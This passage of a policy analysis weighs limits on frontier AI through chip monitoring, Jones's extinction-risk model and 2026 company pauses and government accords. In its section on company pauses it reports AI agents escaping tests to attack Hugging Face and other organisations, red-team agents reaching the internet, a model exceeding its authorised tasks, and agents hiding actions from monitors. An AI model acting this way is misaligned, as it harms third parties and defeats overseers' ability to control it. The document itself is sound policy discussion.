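A limit on frontier AI would give up more if someone had already trained a model that is too dangerous to use. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips, and people would lose some of the AI they already relied on. Deleting the model might not help, because its owner could never prove to a rival government that no copy survived. This is Barnett's strongest reason for acting early, when a limit would give up only future benefits.

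He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and fund research on monitoring, but he does not yet ask them to stop AI development. These measures would cost little compared with a halt, though companies and customers would notice some of them. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead.

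### What inspectors would learn

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone", where inspectors would learn too much. Daley thinks the picture is more mixed. A large training run ranks fairly high on Vaynman and Volpe's scale of distinguishability, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power and cooling equipment. Outsiders can find such a site much more easily than a germ laboratory. But they can't tell from its buildings what the chips are doing, and the same cluster may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

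AI scores badly on integration, and is getting worse as companies and armies adopt it. To check that a training run had stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also show how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its weak points are, and how its best laboratory trains models.

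Remote monitoring technology may not solve this. Daley points out that an analyst with good AI could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. Governments would also have to worry about what a rival could learn from stored records ten years later.

He describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying gives inspectors less access, so its rival is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

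Daley's solution is to let inspectors check the fact they need without seeing anything else. For example, a chip could prove cryptographically that it had not taken part in a large training run, without revealing what it had done. He says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

The MIRI agreement bans large training runs for every purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell military models from civilian ones, but they would still have to tell training from ordinary use. If they couldn't, Barnett writes, governments might have to switch off the chips as a last resort, and everyone would lose the existing models too. How much a limit would give up therefore depends heavily on how good the monitoring is.

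### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even an enormous loss can be worth accepting if the danger is great enough. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a simple model to ask how great it has to be. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a small chance of human extinction. Society should carry on as long as

v × δ < g

where

- g is the growth rate, here 10%.
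- δ is the chance of extinction each year.
- v is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them. They each consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the yearly loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so society should carry on. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. The answer changes somewhere between these two risks, both of which Jones made up to illustrate the trade-off.

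As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption would grow 55-fold, and there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction.

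If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption rises. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years.

Under the formula, people who agree about the danger might still disagree about a limit because they consume different amounts. When γ is 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. That person would gain from continuing at a yearly risk of 2%, a risk the average American should refuse.

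Jones then supposes that society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. An average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest wellbeing that consumption can provide, which leaves a seventh to gain. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually supply much of that seventh anyway, and is worth about half of it after discounting for the wait. Infinite consumption therefore adds only the other half, a fourteenth, or 7.1%.

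Longer life has no such ceiling. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double to 200 years, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, makes the difference even larger. With that lower rate and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is about 3% without the medical gains and over 90% with them.

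Economists usually assume that γ is above 1, which makes the argument from growth alone weak. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which society should tolerate very little risk of extinction however much AI speeds up growth. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. A limit would cost less than that if Acemoglu is right about growth, and far more if Erdil and Besiroglu are.

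The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. It also compares adopting the AI only with never adopting it, and leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, which Jones notes may be best.

His equations can also measure the loss from waiting. When γ is 2, delaying 10% growth for ten years is as bad for society as a 1.6% risk of extinction. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the same delay is as bad as a 5.8% risk, because people whom the AI could have saved would die in the meantime. A ten-year limit is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one, provided that developers can use the time to make AI safer. The loss would be close to the lower figure if specialised tools could deliver the medical advances during the wait, as Aguirre expects, and close to the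 higher one if only the forbidden systems could.

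## What limits on AI have its beneficiaries accepted?

Jones models what society should be willing to give up, but the behaviour of the main beneficiaries is more direct evidence of what they will give up. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most advanced systems, and the American and Chinese governments began talking about the dangers.

### What the companies stopped

The first pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and shifted resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

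| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | The three break-ins |
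| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

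During its September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company also barred internet access. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

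OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check that, but customers could still use the company's existing models, and the pause lasted 11 days, about 3% of a year. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more, since OpenAI had already paid to develop it. But a company might hold back a model that exceeds its instructions simply because it is a bad product.

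### Anthropic's six weeks

The November delay is harder to dismiss because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

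*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial. He says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over China.

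Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if the security work is not good enough by January.

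The most detailed criticism, *Same Song, New Ticker* on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky.

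Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had also released two models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell while the next model was delayed.

Anthropic may have lost more through an earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the company could use Mythos in its own research during those months. Delaying training slows a developer's own progress, in addition to losing the sales and market share that it would lose by delaying a release.

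### Pledges and what became of them

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic was saying that R, the loss to rivals who carry on, had become too large. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse.

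The November delay therefore went further than Anthropic's written policy required. The company didn't wait for its rivals, although it kept the right to decide when to resume.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. He also asked democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its chip export controls. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

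A company gives up very little by publishing an essay or a letter. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This goes further than a public statement and could expose the company to embarrassment or leaks, but evaluators who can only watch and report don't limit what it builds.

The second essay proposes a federal law that would go further. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run as well as before a release. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block their training or use. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period as an experiment.

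The 90-day waiting period would not stop research, because engineers could keep using the previous model. If the new model is only slightly better at AI research, the wait would have little effect. It could slow research substantially if models become able to design their own successors, which is the situation Amodei wants the law to cover.

Amodei says that only a law can make every company comply. Such a law would lower R because it would bind competitors too. It could also favour the large companies that can most easily afford audits, so supporting it isn't necessarily a sacrifice. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes using federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for both measures.

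OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to require better safeguards before each step up. They suggest setting the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. As Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

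Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop developing AI. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The largest cloud companies also kept increasing their investment.

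Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks this isn't nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause research now while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

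### Limits on military use

Anthropic took a larger commercial risk when it resisted the Pentagon's February 2026 demand for the right to use its models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human involvement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which led Anthropic to sue.

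The contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but the label also threatened its sales to companies that work for the Pentagon. By refusing, Anthropic accepted a possible loss to keep two limits on how customers use its models. In the same week, it loosened the limit on how fast it builds them by dropping its promise to pause.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A single supplier's refusal does little to limit an army that can buy elsewhere. Something similar happened in 2018, when Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

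Refusing can also bring benefits. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff. If he is right, easier hiring offsets part of what a company loses by refusing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that sets out four layers of oversight:

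- Internal controls on models during training and use, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor.
- Review by a committee of the company's board.

The accord does not limit how capable a model may be. A company could follow it fully and still train a model ten times larger the next day. An auditor's warning might persuade a board to stop, but the accord leaves the decision to the company.

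The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force.

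Trump doesn't want further international limits on AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, he said that AI had some "bad elements" that need careful management, but that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If the objection is right, a government that expects AI to be central to its power would behave much like this.

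### Binding law

Laws in Europe and the American states do bind AI companies, but they mostly require testing and disclosure.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No, it covers controls, audits and board review |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it requires published safety plans and incident reports |
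| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No, its duties are similar |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Not directly, but regulators can order a model off the market |
| EU bans on certain uses | Yes, since February 2025 | No, they forbid uses such as social scoring |
| Amodei's proposed law | Not enacted | Potentially, because regulators could block training |

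The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose serious risks. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious accidents. This training compute threshold is weaker than the one in the MIRI agreement, because crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The EU can withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but that would not stop anyone from training it elsewhere. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so European governments have less to lose from such limits than the United States would.

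In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enormous harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53. The legislature was willing to restrict an important local industry, so the objection is wrong if it means that no such majority ever forms. But the bill that became law placed little burden on the industry.

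Governments have also loosened some rules before they took effect. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education, to late 2027 and 2028.

### The United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither promised any limits, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

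Before the leaders' next meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the US and China, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that people should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and a vaguer one from the Chinese news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

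If both governments keep to it, this is partial restraint on one dangerous use. They may be giving up little for now, since few commanders want to hand major decisions to a machine. They could be giving up more if AI becomes so fast that waiting for a person loses a battle, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was waiting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

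### Chip export controls

The United States has used binding law to limit AI much more readily when the limits fall on China. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November it announced that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been using data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt.

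The exemption shows why these controls aren't self-restraint. An American company can put the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and train whatever it likes. Trump has suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips, which Nvidia makes, after a wait of two or three years, when better ones will have replaced them. He evidently wants the US to stay ahead of China, which it can do while building AI as fast as possible. The closest precedent is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which left British mills free to use the machines.

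One beneficiary, Nvidia, does give up sales in a very large market, as British machine-makers did. The controls therefore show that the US government will overrule a powerful company, but not whether it would accept a loss for the country as a whole.

Export controls might still make a real limit easier or harder to agree on. Amodei supports them and argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. In the inequality, a longer lead lowers R, so a company or country can slow down without falling behind. But if China is short of chips, it may see a joint limit as a way to keep it permanently behind, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan in 1946.

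### What the pauses count for

The objection can explain most of the company pauses. An agent that breaks into another business exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so D, the harm the developer avoids by stopping, was large and would have fallen on the company itself. The companies also didn't have to give up the technology to fix the problem, since the pauses were short and covered only part of the work, and they could keep selling their existing models.

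Even Anthropic's November delay was partly self-protection. Stolen weights would give a rival the company's most valuable asset, and Anthropic had just asked investors for $81.3 billion. The delay is better evidence than the others because it came before any accident, but six weeks is short compared with the ten-year limit in Jones's calculation.

The pauses are evidence against the cruder claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic had more to gain from frontier AI than almost any other company, yet several times in about four months they stopped important work without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. This is consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can delay a technology.

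The governments' record fits the objection better. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on the capability of its own models, and the measures they had agreed to would hardly slow either country.

### What a real test would look like

A company would face a much harder test if safety required it to hold back, for a year or more, a finished model that was clearly better than its rivals' and would earn a great deal. Outsiders would need to see the schedule and confirm that work had stopped. Someone other than the company would have to decide when it could resume, because a developer that sets its own standard can always lower it. If the company waited while competitors caught up, it would lose an advantage that its existing models couldn't replace.

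The test for a government would be whether it accepted a cap that stopped its own companies while they were ahead. The United States would have to accept a limit on training that also bound OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and let foreigners check compliance. A vote in Congress on Amodei's waiting period would be a smaller test, because the law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones.

Anthropic's January date could also be informative if the security work is unfinished by then and a rival has just released a better model. Starting pretraining anyway would support the objection, while waiting several more months would be stronger evidence against it than anything the company has done so far. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the work was finished unless the embedded evaluators can publish what they see.
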